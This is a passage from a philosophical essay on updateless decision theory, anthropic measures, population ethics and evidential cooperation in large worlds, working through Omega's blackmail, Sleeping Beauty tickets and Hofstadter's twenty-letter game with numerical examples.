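A sceptic can object that this only moves the free parameter from the prior to the measure. A decision theorist who wants the agent to pay chooses a prior that gives heads one half, and a metaphysician who wants the same result chooses a measure that does so, but neither has explained why it should be one half. The metaphysician may even have the weaker position, since an agent can choose a machine that gives whatever w its intuitions require, and then cite w as its reason for acting on them.

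Schmied can answer that a fully updateless agent always needed a prior, so the reframing didn't introduce the parameter. A partly updateless agent needs both a prior and a rule for which evidence to set aside. If the weights of other branches are facts about what exists, or express the agent's settled concern for them, the agent doesn't need a separate rule.

A measure is also used for other purposes, which makes it harder to adjust for a single puzzle. If the Born rule gives a quantum branch one part in a million of the weight, an agent can't give it half just because it wants to pay Omega. If the agent changed weights this way in general, the results of experiments would stop making sense. It also can't give every freak observer the same weight as an ordinary person without asking why its own experience is so orderly. A prior has to meet similar tests if the agent uses it for forecasting,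 so this answer works best against someone who uses the updateless prior only to choose policies.

These tests can't check the weight of every unrealised branch. If we take any measure and divide by 1,000 the weight of all universes whose laws conflict with what people have observed, no future forecast will change, because those universes no longer play any part in forecasting. But if the coin could have landed heads only under such laws, and w was one half, this change reduces w to 1/1,001. The expected value of paying Omega then falls from $4,950 to about -$90.

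That division could arise naturally, though a defender of simplicity might call it arbitrary. A factor of 1,000 corresponds to a difference of only about ten bits in program length. Physicists designing a programming language for their own use would probably make the laws of their own universe easy to write, perhaps with a single built-in command, so that other laws took longer. They could not determine by experiment whether someone deciding about Omega should use that language.

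## Possible people and population ethics

An agent that has settled how much weight each person gets still has to decide how to use the weights. It could try to raise the weighted total of everyone's welfare, or the weighted average, or it could ignore anyone who would exist only if it acted in a certain way. Population ethics studies these aims. Its basic question, according to *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016), is how to treat people who will exist only if we make certain choices. The blackmailed agent faces a version of this question. Refusing to pay makes a history without the threat more likely, so the agent's choice affects which versions of it exist as well as how they fare.

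### Who counts

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 8. We could add ten more people with a welfare of 4 each, but this would lower the first ten to 7 each. On the total view, the better population is the one with the greater sum of welfare, so we should add them, because the sum would rise from 80 to 110. On the average view, the better population is the one with more welfare per person, so we shouldn't, because the average would fall from 8 to 5.5.

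On person-affecting views, how much someone's welfare matters depends on when or whether they exist. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* distinguishes several such views. Necessitarians give full weight only to people who will exist whatever we choose. Here those are the first ten, who would each lose 1 if we added the second ten, so on this view we shouldn't add anyone. Actualists give full weight to everyone who actually exists. If we don't add the second ten, they don't count and nobody has lost anything. If we do add them, they count, and if a good life is better for someone than never existing, their total gain of 40 outweighs the first ten's total loss of 10.

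Thornley illustrates the stakes by comparing two donations of $4,500. A malaria charity could use the money to give one child 70 more years of life. A charity that works on nuclear risk might use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years of good life in expectation. The total view favours the second donation. Someone with a person-affecting view can prefer the first, because almost all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist. She might refuse to give Omega $100 for a similar reason.

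### Actual people and actual evidence

An agent that updates gives no weight to branches its evidence has ruled out, and an actualist gives no weight to people who never exist. Both can defend this by saying that nobody is there to be harmed. Both also have trouble keeping to their plans.

*The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) describes a two-stage choice in which only Alice counts at first. If you stop now, only Alice will ever exist, with a welfare of 3. If you go on, Bob will exist too, and you will choose either to give Alice 2 and Bob 5 or to give Alice 4 and Bob 1. Both of them will count by then, so you would choose the first option, for a total of 7 instead of 5. You foresee this and stop, because 3 is better for Alice than 2. But she would have had 4 if you had gone on and then favoured her. If you instead ignored what you would do later and went on, aiming for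 the 4, you would change your mind once Bob counted and leave Alice with 2.

In another of Gustafsson's cases, if you stop at the first stage, only Alice exists, with welfare 2. If you go on, you can either give Alice 1 and Bob 7, or have Alice exist alone with 3. A utilitarian who counts only actual people would give Alice 1 and Bob 7 at the second stage, and so would stop at the first. Alice then gets 2 when she could have had 3, and no one else exists in either outcome.

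These cases resemble blackmail, where an agent that updates would have planned to refuse but then pays. However, the blackmailed agent changes its mind because it learns something, whereas you learn nothing new about Alice and Bob. You change whose welfare you count, so the closer parallel is Wei Dai's egoist, whose values shift after the copying.

Actualism also excludes people, whereas updating excludes whole courses of events. The blackmailed agent is the same person whether or not the threat arrives, so an actualist can compare how that person fares in each case. Actualism alone therefore doesn't imply that the agent should pay. Conversely, an agent that updates can care a great deal about people who may never exist, as long as its evidence leaves their existence open.

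The two views converge again if every possible world is real. An actualist would then have no merely possible people to ignore, unless "actual" means only "in this universe". An agent that updates could no longer say that nobody lives in the other branch.

Under actualism, whether an act is right can depend on whether we perform it. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer considers creating Joy, who would be happy, or Misery, who would be miserable. Most people think we do nothing wrong by not creating Joy, and a simple actualism agrees, because nobody actual has missed out. But it also makes creating Misery permissible if we don't do it and wrong if we do. Spencer argues that no act can be permissible only for those who don't perform it. He therefore proposes a "stable" actualism that excludes such permissions, so that creating Misery is wrong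 whether or not we create her.

We could also judge each of the blackmailed agent's policies by the situation it leads to. If Omega never errs, an agent whose policy is to pay receives the threat, and paying is then its best option. An agent whose policy is to refuse receives no threat and loses nothing. Each policy looks fine to the agent that has it, even though a policy of refusing would have saved the payer $100. Similarly, creating Joy and not creating her each look fine when judged from the situation that results.

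Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The parent trap*, object to every existing theory on which an act's rightness depends on whether the agent performs it. They show that, under these theories, adding a forbidden option to the agent's choices can create a duty to have happy children, even if this makes the parent worse off. They also consider two new theories that avoid this result, but find that these sometimes permit creating miserable people.

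A milder position gives possible people somewhat less weight, rather than none. In *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell holds that we have reason to create good lives but may be modestly partial to people who exist anyway.

### A ticket that pays on tails

Views about populations can also serve the same function as rules for updating. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) starts from a version of Sleeping Beauty in which no Beauty exists before the coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, one copy of her comes into existence; if it lands tails, two do, in identical rooms. Each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Because the copies are identical, they all make the same choice.

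Let x be the price. A total utilitarian adds up the gains of both copies on tails, so a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x,

and she pays up to 2/3 of a dollar. An average utilitarian who cares only about the copies counts the average gain on tails, so for her the policy is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she pays up to half a dollar. Neither calculation uses any probability except the coin's one half. Yet the total utilitarian bets like someone who follows SIA and gives tails a probability of two thirds, and the average utilitarian bets like someone who follows SSA and leaves it at one half. As with Ann and Ben, if a copy turns down a ticket at 60 cents, we can't tell whether her beliefs or her ethics are responsible.

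Mixing the two methods leads to overpaying, through the same double counting as in the calculator bet. An EDT agent who first updated to two thirds and then added up both copies' gains would pay up to 80 cents. At a price of 75 cents, her policy loses an average of 12.5 cents, calculated using the prior.

Armstrong thinks the usual betting arguments for SIA assume something about how much the copies value one another. A result from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) relies on such an assumption, that payoffs add up across wakings. In that case, a CDT agent who gives heads one third always maximises her overall expected payout, while one who gives it one half sometimes doesn't. This result would give an agent who wanted the best average payout per waking no reason to adopt one third.

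The average view has a complication of its own. If Beauty also cares about n people outside the experiment, one more copy hardly changes the size of the population, and her highest price becomes

2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n).

This is 50 cents when n is 0, about 57 cents when n is 1, and about 65 cents when n is 10. With billions of outsiders, it is just under 2/3 of a dollar. SSA has the same feature, since a larger reference class brings its answers closer to SIA's. Both cases require a decision about which people belong in the calculation.

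Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because selfishness could mean caring about one's body or about whoever has one's mind. Suppose the single copy on heads is equally likely to be in either of two bodies. A copy that cares only about her own body loses x with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so she will pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. A copy that cares about whichever version exists on heads, but only about herself on tails, will pay up to half a dollar.

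Armstrong calls his approach anthropic decision theory and regards it as UDT and FDT applied to questions about observers. He justifies it by arguing that if Beauty existed before the toss, she would bind her later selves to the best policy. For copies with no earlier self, he adds the principle that an agent's history shouldn't matter if its present options, probabilities and payoffs are the same. If someone offered to sell a newly woken Beauty her lost memories, just long enough to help her decide about the ticket, it seems she shouldn't pay anything for them.

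Someone who defends updating can accept this and draw the opposite conclusion. If history is irrelevant, perhaps an agent with an earlier self should choose by its updated beliefs, as an agent without a past would. Armstrong's argument needs both the principle and the assumption that agents do what they would have bound themselves to do. It doesn't conflict with DiGiovanni's complaint that beliefs shouldn't depend on values, because Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems and doesn't tell the copies what to believe.

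Anthropic decision theory uses "self-confirming linkings" to handle agents who aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so the belief comes true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, so the belief is false. Agents that follow Armstrong's theory adopt self-confirming linkings with others who would do the same. If each copy has an even chance of valuing the ticket at 5 cents more than it pays, the belief that they will choose alike is still self-confirming, but only if the price is below about 67 cents or above about 72 cents.

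Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) applies the same theory to Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, a thought experiment in which physics has not settled whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher uses SIA to conclude that the larger universe is almost certainly the real one, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. On Armstrong's account, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he gains only once if he is right, but a total utilitarian accepts the extreme odds, because a trillion trillion people collect the winnings if he is right. Armstrong finds this no stranger than other cases in which a huge benefit outweighs a tiny probability.

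The Doomsday argument gets similar treatment. According to this argument, we should expect humanity to die out fairly soon, because we would be unusually early humans if it had a long future. Suppose humanity has an even chance of reaching 10 trillion people in all, and otherwise stops at 100 billion. An average utilitarian can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives and one that pays $1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The coin ticket is worth about 50 times as much to her, because it can pay out in the smaller population, where a dollar raises the average more. She therefore bets as if she expected extinction, even though she thinks it no more likely than anyone else does.

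### Whether a duplicate adds anything

The total utilitarian counts the two copies on tails as two people, although their experiences are exactly alike. To set her highest price, she needs to know how much the second copy's gain counts. If it counted for only a fraction s of the first's, that price would be (1 + s)/(2 + s), which is 60 cents when s is one half and 50 cents when s is 0.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state already occurs somewhere, none of us could cause or prevent any experience. The one-experience view would also undermine science. In an infinite universe where the background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin, some observers still measure 3.1 because their instruments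 fail. We can learn from our own reading because far more observers see 2.7. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible reading would occur about as often as any other, and we would learn nothing from ours.

He also suggests that a mind running on a computer made of copper wires becomes two when someone inserts insulation along the middle of each wire, even if no current was crossing there, because each half can now respond to inputs on its own. He argues that if the components are unreliable, the number of identical experiences can be a fraction. On this view, splitting a computer adds experience, whereas under UDASSA the total weight stays the same.

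Wei Dai has the opposite intuition about value. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, he imagines that we live in a simulation running in 100 identical copies, and that its owners have nearly run out of money. They can either keep one copy running for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, but Dai prefers the certain option and expects most people to agree.

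One commenter tested this by supposing that someone else is running 50 more copies, which are sure to continue. The two options then seem about equally good, which suggests people want at least one copy to survive and care much less about the rest. But if copies anywhere in the multiverse count, we should hardly mind dying. Dai sees this problem and says that our intuition doesn't extend fully to quantum branches or other possible worlds, though we have no theory of why not.

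In the comments, Dai asks whether the preference comes from a belief that identical brains share one experience, or from the view that two identical experiences aren't worth twice as much as one. Bostrom's point about scientific evidence counts only against the belief, because someone who thinks there are many experiences of seeing 2.7 can learn from their frequency, whatever value she puts on them. Bostrom's point about infinite universes counts against both, because if repeating an experience adds no value and every experience already occurs, nothing we do can make the world better or worse.

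Copying also creates difficulties for person-affecting views. When one person splits into two, it is unclear whether either of them is the original or both are extra people, and necessitarians and actualists need to know this to say whose welfare counts. Thornley argues that these views either run into the problems they were supposed to avoid or turn out not to be very person-affecting. He also has some sympathy for a shorter argument that there may be no fact about which copy is the original, and that our obligations can't depend on a question with no answer.

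### More lives or better ones

In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if the universe is so large that everyone who could exist does exist somewhere, then not having a child here only means that more of that child's life happens elsewhere, and doesn't deprive the child of existence. He concludes that we should put more effort into improving lives here and less into creating them. He wants as large a share as possible of his own future selves to be happy, and doesn't care about having more of them. He says he isn't sure the argument makes sense.

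Yudkowsky imagines a universe with 999 babies in happy regions for every one in an unhappy region. The happy regions could have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, which would reduce the unhappy share from 0.1% to about 0.01%. He doesn't think they should. A total utilitarian would be indifferent, because the sum of happiness is the same.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on both the size of the universe and the premise that existing in more places is worth little to someone who already exists. Without that premise, a total utilitarian has the same reason to create a happy child whether or not the child also exists elsewhere, because the child adds as much to the total either way.

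Commenters asked how we could change the share of happy lives if every possible life occurs anyway. Yudkowsky answered that we might change how much of a mind exists, though he had no paradox-free account of this. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky's view would lead us to neglect the people he wants to favour. The commenter reasoned that the people around us are probably common in the universe, so it would take a lot of effort to change the share of their versions that are happy. A few simulations could do much more for a rare, exotic being.

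*What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?* offers a way to value proportions without valuing copies. Each type of experience counts once, however many observers have it, but we can improve what it leads to. Suppose 1,000 observers share an experience, and 900 of them go on to be happy while 100 suffer. If we rescue 50 of the 100, the happy share rises from 90% to 95%. Duplicating the whole universe would change nothing. This answers Bostrom's worry that we could make no difference, but the number of copies still determines how much weight each outcome gets, and in an infinite universe those weights need a measure.

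### Measure as a weight on welfare

Some defenders of UDASSA argue that if a measure determines how strongly observers should expect to be in each position, it should also determine how much the welfare of whoever is in that position counts.

The "veil of ignorance", an old idea in ethics, makes this attractive. Behind the veil, we choose for everyone by asking what would be best for ourselves if we didn't know who we were. Thomas defends a principle of this kind, and notes that some versions lead to total utilitarianism. If a measure gives the probability of being each person, then being self-interested behind the veil is the same as caring about everyone in proportion to their measure. An agent behind the veil has set aside all its evidence about who it is, so it is updateless in at least that respect.

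Using a measure doesn't settle whether to follow the total or the average view, though. The weights have a fixed sum, so a new person's weight must come from other things. Suppose 100 people have equal weight and a welfare of 10, and we add someone with a welfare of 5. If her weight comes from the other people, the weighted sum of welfare falls by about half a percent, as the average does. But UDASSA can also give weight to rocks and numbers. If her weight comes from those, the weighted sum rises by about half a percent, as the total does. To tell which happens, we would need to know how adding a person changes the shortest descriptions of everything else.

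It would be hard to do without weights altogether. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* finds a tension between the many-worlds interpretation and the view that copies can't matter because the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined. For example, if a drive has a one in a million chance of ending in a crash, then under that interpretation the crash happens in some branches and a safe arrival in others. Someone who ignored how much of each there was would have no reason to prefer this drive to one that nearly always ended in a crash.

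This is a good argument for weighing quantum branches by the Born rule, but not for treating measure as only a matter of how much we care. Yudkowsky doubts that values alone can determine measure, because of the same worry about wishful thinking that Dai's critic raised. If measure is instead a fact about what to expect, we need a further ethical claim to conclude that people with less of it deserve less help.

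### What a branch is worth

Discounting other branches also raises a question from population ethics, which is how much lives are worth apart from the payoff at stake. In Armstrong's problem, we can ignore this question because buying a ticket doesn't affect who exists. A blackmailed agent can't always ignore it, because its policy affects how weight is divided between branches with a threat and branches without one.

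The following illustration comes from no source. Let V be the value, in dollars, of the agent's life in a branch where nobody threatens it. We measure V from a zero point, the level at which a life adds nothing to the total. Suppose the agent ranks policies by the prior but multiplies everything in the unblackmailed branches by k. With the amounts from before, its policies are worth

paying: 0.99(V − 100) + 0.01kV

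refusing: 0.01(V − 1,000) + 0.99kV.

Refusing therefore beats paying by

89 − 0.98V(1 − k).

When k is 1, V doesn't affect the comparison and refusing is $89 better. When k is less than 1, refusing has a hidden drawback because it moves 98% of the prior weight into branches that count for less, where the agent loses part of the value of its whole life.

| Discount factor k | Value of the life V | Refusing minus paying | Choice |
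|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | +$89 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | $0 | +$89 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | $1,000 | +$79.20 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | $10,000 | −$9 | Pay |
| 0.99 | −$10,000 | +$187 | Refuse |

If the agent values its life at $5 million, even a 1% discount is enough to make it pay, because it refuses only if k is above about 0.99998. A discount that small may seem as modest as Chappell's partiality, although his concerns different people and not versions of one person. If the agent's life is worth less than nothing, discounting makes refusing more attractive, because the bad life then occurs mostly in branches that count for less.

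Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't usually affect a choice, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the agent does. Here the weights sum to 0.99 + 0.01k if the agent pays and to 0.01 + 0.99k if it refuses. The agent could divide each policy's value by the sum of its weights, which amounts to taking an average over its versions instead of a total. V then drops out, and the expected losses are

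paying: $99 / (0.99 + 0.01k)

refusing: $10 / (0.01 + 0.99k).

When k is 0.99, the losses are about $99 and $10, so the agent refuses to pay, however much its life is worth. It switches to paying only when k falls below about one eleventh, the threshold from Schmied's argument. When k is 0, the losses are $100 and $1,000, the same as for an agent that updates. Updating therefore corresponds to averaging, because an agent that updates considers only how well things go in the branch it sees, not how likely its policy made that branch.

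An agent that prefers totals has to decide where zero lies. Thomas raises a similar problem for the veil of ignorance, where the answer depends on what a chance of not existing is worth to someone. The agent could avoid the problem by leaving V out and counting only gains and losses within each branch, much as some people are neutral about creating happy lives. But Thomas warns that such neutrality easily extends to too many choices. Suppose one policy would probably lead to a branch where the agent's life is wonderful, and another to a branch where it is miserable, and neither policy changes anything within the branches. An agent that counted only those gains and losses would have no reason to prefer the first.

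## Cooperation with distant agents who hold other values

The sacrifices considered so far mostly benefit copies or other versions of the agent, which want roughly what it wants. A large universe would also contain agents who reason much as we do but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that we should act partly on those agents' values, because if we do, that is evidence that they act partly on ours. How much weight to give their values depends on how common our own are, and an updateless agent may have to estimate this without counting the fact that it holds its values as evidence.

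### Twenty letters

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) bases the argument on a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter writes to 20 people who can't communicate with one another. Anyone who answers "C" earns $2 for each of the others, and anyone who answers "D" earns $5 for themselves. They each care only about their own money, and Hofstadter tells them he chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

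Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by answering D. If everyone reasons that way, each gets $5, but if everyone answers C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A CDT agent answers D. An EDT agent asks how much its own answer tells it about the others. If answering C instead of D raises the probability that each of the others answers C by d, the agent should answer C when

38d > 5,

that is, when d is above about 13%.

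Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Oesterheld thinks it rarely matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide.

### From the letters to the universe

We have much less evidence about agents we can never meet. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* points out that someone who left Earth now at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. If the universe is large enough, some of the agents out there probably think about problems like Hofstadter's much as we do.

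Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with broader values. (He assumes for now that utilities can be compared between agents.) Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of it but also with wars, loneliness and blood sports. She could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little of the art. If the two think alike, the first woman's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too, and relieving the suffering in the second world is worth far more to the first woman than the slight reduction she gives up in her own.

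Such cooperation works only if the agents care about what happens in places they can't affect. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, also assumes that a large enough impact on those places would matter more to them than anything nearby. And we can't grant some wishes from a distance. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, we can't help a distant agent who wants to eat ice cream, but we could make green triangles for one who wants our part of the universe to contain them.

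The agents needn't be able to help each other directly. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Each could follow the rule of helping whoever's choice is evidence about their own. Alice then helps Charlie, although Charlie does nothing for her. But her following the rule is evidence that Bob follows it too, and therefore that he helps her.

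In acausal trade, by contrast, agents who can't communicate predict or simulate each other, and each helps on condition that the other does. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubts that this differs so clearly from ECL. If two agents were alike until one adopted ECL, adopting it may have ended the correlation that ECL relies on. That agent therefore has to check that its choice is still evidence about the other's after it has taken the correlation into account, and this may look much like the reasoning in acausal trade.

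A weak correlation can be enough if there are many agents. With 1,000 other participants in Hofstadter's game, d would only have to be above 0.25%. But the total sacrifice ECL requires also grows with the number of agents, because those who share our values make the same sacrifice when they reason as we do. Whether ECL is worthwhile therefore depends on how many agents share our values, how many don't, and how strongly our choice correlates with each group's.

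### Setting the terms

Oesterheld argues that the participants get the most from cooperating if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Suppose Mia can produce either 1 unit of what she wants or 1.5 units of what Leo wants, and Leo has the equivalent choice. If each counts the other's units at half the value of their own, each values helping at 0.75, so neither helps and each gets 1. If both count all units equally, both help and each gets 1.5.

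The remaining question is which weights to use. Multiplying all of Leo's utilities by ten wouldn't change what he prefers, but it would increase his influence on the sum tenfold. Johannes Treutlein's *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats the choice as a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He argues against simply rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range and suggests that the agents might instead settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of each side's gain over having no deal. Agents who can't communicate need a solution that each would think of independently, and this one is well known and fairly simple.

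In an illustration with made-up numbers, two groups can reach any pair of scores whose squares add up to 100. If both would score 0 without a deal, the Nash solution gives each about 7.07, which they reach by weighting their utilities equally. If the first group would instead score 3.5 without a deal and the second would still score 0, the solution becomes 8 for the first group and 6 for the second, with gains of 4.5 and 6. To reach it, everyone gives the first group's utility a weight of 4 and the second's a weight of 3.

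The groups might prefer different terms if they agreed before learning which was stronger. Unequal weights would give each group an even chance of scoring 8 or 6, for an average of 7, whereas equal weights guarantee 7.07. Once the first group knows it is stronger, it would rather have the 8. Agents can thus compromise whether or not they update, but updating can change the terms.

### Correlation without updatelessness

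Schmied at first thought ECL was an exception to his claim that humans can make the great commitment without worrying about what happened before they made it. Distant agents might already be following strategies that they would all have been better off ruling out in advance, so he thought ECL needed a commitment from an earlier standpoint. When a commenter asked how ECL differed from other problems in which an agent's choice is evidence about someone else's, Schmied replied that he couldn't see what distinguished it from a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. He agreed that ECL doesn't need updatelessness, only a decision theory that takes the correlation into account.

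An EDT agent can update on everything in Hofstadter's letter and still answer C, because it doesn't learn the others' answers from the letter. But if it sees the other 19 answers before sending its own, its answer is no longer evidence about theirs, so it takes the $5. Before looking, while its choice was still evidence about what people like it would do, it would have preferred to commit to C.

Updatelessness could matter for ECL if some distant agents know a great deal about us. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives the example of superintelligences that already know all our actions. From their point of view our actions are fixed, so their own choices may give them no new evidence about ours. Updatelessness might restore the correlation, because they would choose as they would have before learning about us. For the same reason, people who want to practise ECL may have to decide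 when to stop learning about other civilisations.

### Forgetting one's own values

After Schmied's concession, a commenter argued that updatelessness could still matter for ECL. Much of our reason for thinking our values are common comes from what we have observed. If we went updateless "all the way", we would lose that reason and might give more weight to other values when deciding what to promote. The commenter also thought that an EDT agent has a strong case for going updateless, because it counts evidence twice if it updates. In the same exchange, Schmied proposed asking what exists or matters instead.

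To see how much the commenter's point could change, suppose that there are two equally likely hypotheses about a universe with a fixed, large number of agents. Either 90% of them share our values or 10% do, and the rest all share one other set of values. If we treat ourselves as a random agent, finding that we hold our values makes the first hypothesis more likely:

(½ × 0.9) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 90%.

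The expected share of agents with our values is then

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

If we don't update on our own values, it is

½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%.

SIA gives the 82% figure, and so does SSA if the reference class includes all agents. Minimal SSA gives 50%, because someone with exactly our evidence exists under both hypotheses. Agents with the other values can make the same calculation, so if everyone updates by SIA, each side expects its own values to have an 82% share.

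Whether to cooperate can depend on this difference. Suppose every agent can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other side values, and all agents make the same choice. The table shows the gain for our values, in units per agent in the universe.

| Hypothesis or average | All help their own side | All help the other side | Effect of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% share our values | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
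| 10% share our values | 0.1 | 2.7 | +2.6 |
| Average after updating | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.28 |
| Average by the prior | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |

An agent therefore helps its own side if it updates on its values, and the other side if it doesn't. Both sides reason the same way, so if everyone updates, nobody cooperates, even though cooperation would triple the total produced.

But someone who refuses to cooperate can point to the first row. If most agents share our values, cooperation leaves those values worse off, and the larger gain occurs only under the other hypothesis. If only the first hypothesis describes anything real, cooperating is like paying Omega, because we give something up for the sake of a universe that turned out not to exist.

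The two hypotheses could instead describe two equally large regions of one universe. Half of all agents would then share our values, whatever we learned about our own region. An EDT agent could update on everything and still cooperate if it cared about both regions and its choice was evidence about what agents did in both. In that version, we need to know whether the other region exists.

### What an agent may forget

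Schmied thought that the commenter had found a real problem, how to weigh all the possibilities, but that talk of updatelessness obscured it. His complaint about selective updatelessness was prompted by the commenter's argument, in which an agent had forgotten its values, its ways of deciding and the existence of its whole civilisation, but remembered that civilisation's physics. If it had forgotten the physics too, it wouldn't have known whether the case for ECL applied to it.

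In the numerical example, forgetting the size of the universe makes no difference, because the averages are the same in a small world as in a large one. Suppose a small world has a single agent, who was equally likely to have our values or the other ones. Under the prior, a policy of helping its own side is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to our values. A policy of helping the other side is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, because the agent might have had the other values and produced 3 units for ours.

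So a fully updateless agent can still have a reason to compromise after it disregards what it has learned about cosmology. But the other party may now be someone the agent could have been, who doesn't exist anywhere. Schmied is right that the usual case for ECL no longer applies, because it relies on real agents elsewhere. The agent has to rely on whatever justifies giving weight to an unrealised branch.

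Being completely updateless would also remove our reasons for considering only two sets of values. What we know about evolution and culture suggests that some goals are more common than others. Without that knowledge, an agent would need a prior over every goal anyone could have, including filling the universe with green triangles. If that prior gave equal weight to 100 sets of values, ours would get 1% of the weight.

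One principled way to stop short of this would be to use only the evidence that all parties to the compromise share. Astronomers should measure the same expansion of the universe whatever they value, so both sides in the example could accept that the universe is large and still start from 50%. Neither side would count its own values as evidence, because the other side doesn't share them. This rule also suits the purpose of ECL, since agents who can't communicate have to arrive at the same weights independently. It resembles a veil of ignorance that hides who people are but not the general facts about their world.

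I think this answers the charge that the selection is arbitrary, but it leaves two difficulties. First, we have to decide who the parties are before we can know what evidence they share. If we count only agents who live in large universes, we have already used our cosmology. If we also count agents who might have lived in small ones, they don't share our evidence that the universe is large. Second, evidence about our own position can also be evidence about the world. The fact that we hold our values is evidence about who we are, but also evidence that such values are common. If we set aside "only" facts about ourselves, we therefore also set aside some of what we know about the universe.

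Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes an agent that is selective for another reason. An EDT agent rewrites itself so that it will keep cooperating after its correlations with other agents change. The rewritten agent tries to benefit the agents its predecessor was correlated with at the time of the rewrite, and doesn't cooperate in the same way with agents it becomes correlated with later. But it still wants to find out who the original partners were, and it changes whom it helps as it learns more.

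That agent holds one fact fixed, the date at which its correlations count, and can keep learning about everything else, including cosmology. The date isn't arbitrary, because it is when the agent actually rewrote itself. However, a person who did this today would already know her own values, so she would start from the 82%. To get back to 50%, she would have to imagine a commitment made before she knew what she valued. Finnveden's agent shows that selective updatelessness can make sense, but not that we should forget our own values.

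### Whether the correlation reaches other values

So far, the example has assumed that our choice is equally good evidence about both sides. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide the decisions of humans and early AIs, and probably also those of advanced superintelligences. He outlines a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

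Jim Buhler makes a related argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he says he may no longer fully agree with it. He argues that two agents' choices are correlated only if the agents process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence; it isn't enough that both accept a theory such as EDT. If Alice has just eaten lunch and has to guess whose choice is most like hers, she should pick herself before lunch over a stranger from another part of the universe who also believes in ECL. Agents who think this much alike probably share an origin, and a shared origin tends to produce shared values. Buhler accepts that ECL is right in theory, but doubts that we can find out which other values to help, or how much.

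We can add this to the example. Let r be the strength of our correlation with agents who hold the other values, as a fraction of our correlation with agents who share ours. If a share s of agents have our values, cooperating benefits our values when

3(1 − s)r > s.

At 50%, r has to be above one third, but at 82% it would have to be above about 1.5, so our choice would have to be better evidence about people who disagree with us than about people who agree. If agents are more than three times as correlated with those who share their values as with those who don't, even an agent that has set aside its own values shouldn't cooperate on these terms.

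Cooperation is easier to defend when the other side gains more for each unit we give up. In Oesterheld's case of the woman who cares only about suffering, the other side gains 100 for every 1 that she gives up. With a gain of 100 instead of 3, r only has to be above 1% if half of all agents share our values, or about 4.6% if 82% do. Buhler's argument is therefore most damaging if the correlation is close to zero, or if we can't tell which acts would help.

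The commenter who discussed ECL with Schmied mentioned that becoming fully updateless might also remove our reason to think that our values are especially closely tied to how we make decisions. In the example, that would bring r back up to 1. But if Buhler is right about the actual universe, the distant agents we hope to influence still won't reciprocate, whatever we have chosen to disregard. An updateless agent would have to accept that loss for the sake of universes where values and decisions are less closely tied.

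*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* offers a different reply. Agents in very different circumstances could all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone they do ECL with. If their positions are similar enough when they make that choice, it doesn't matter that their later options have little in common. A commenter found this premise plausible but wasn't convinced, because when someone later faces an act that would help other values but require a sacrifice, their choice may be evidence only about people facing similar acts, not about who made the original commitment. The commenter also distinguished sincerely intending to help from making one's future self do so.

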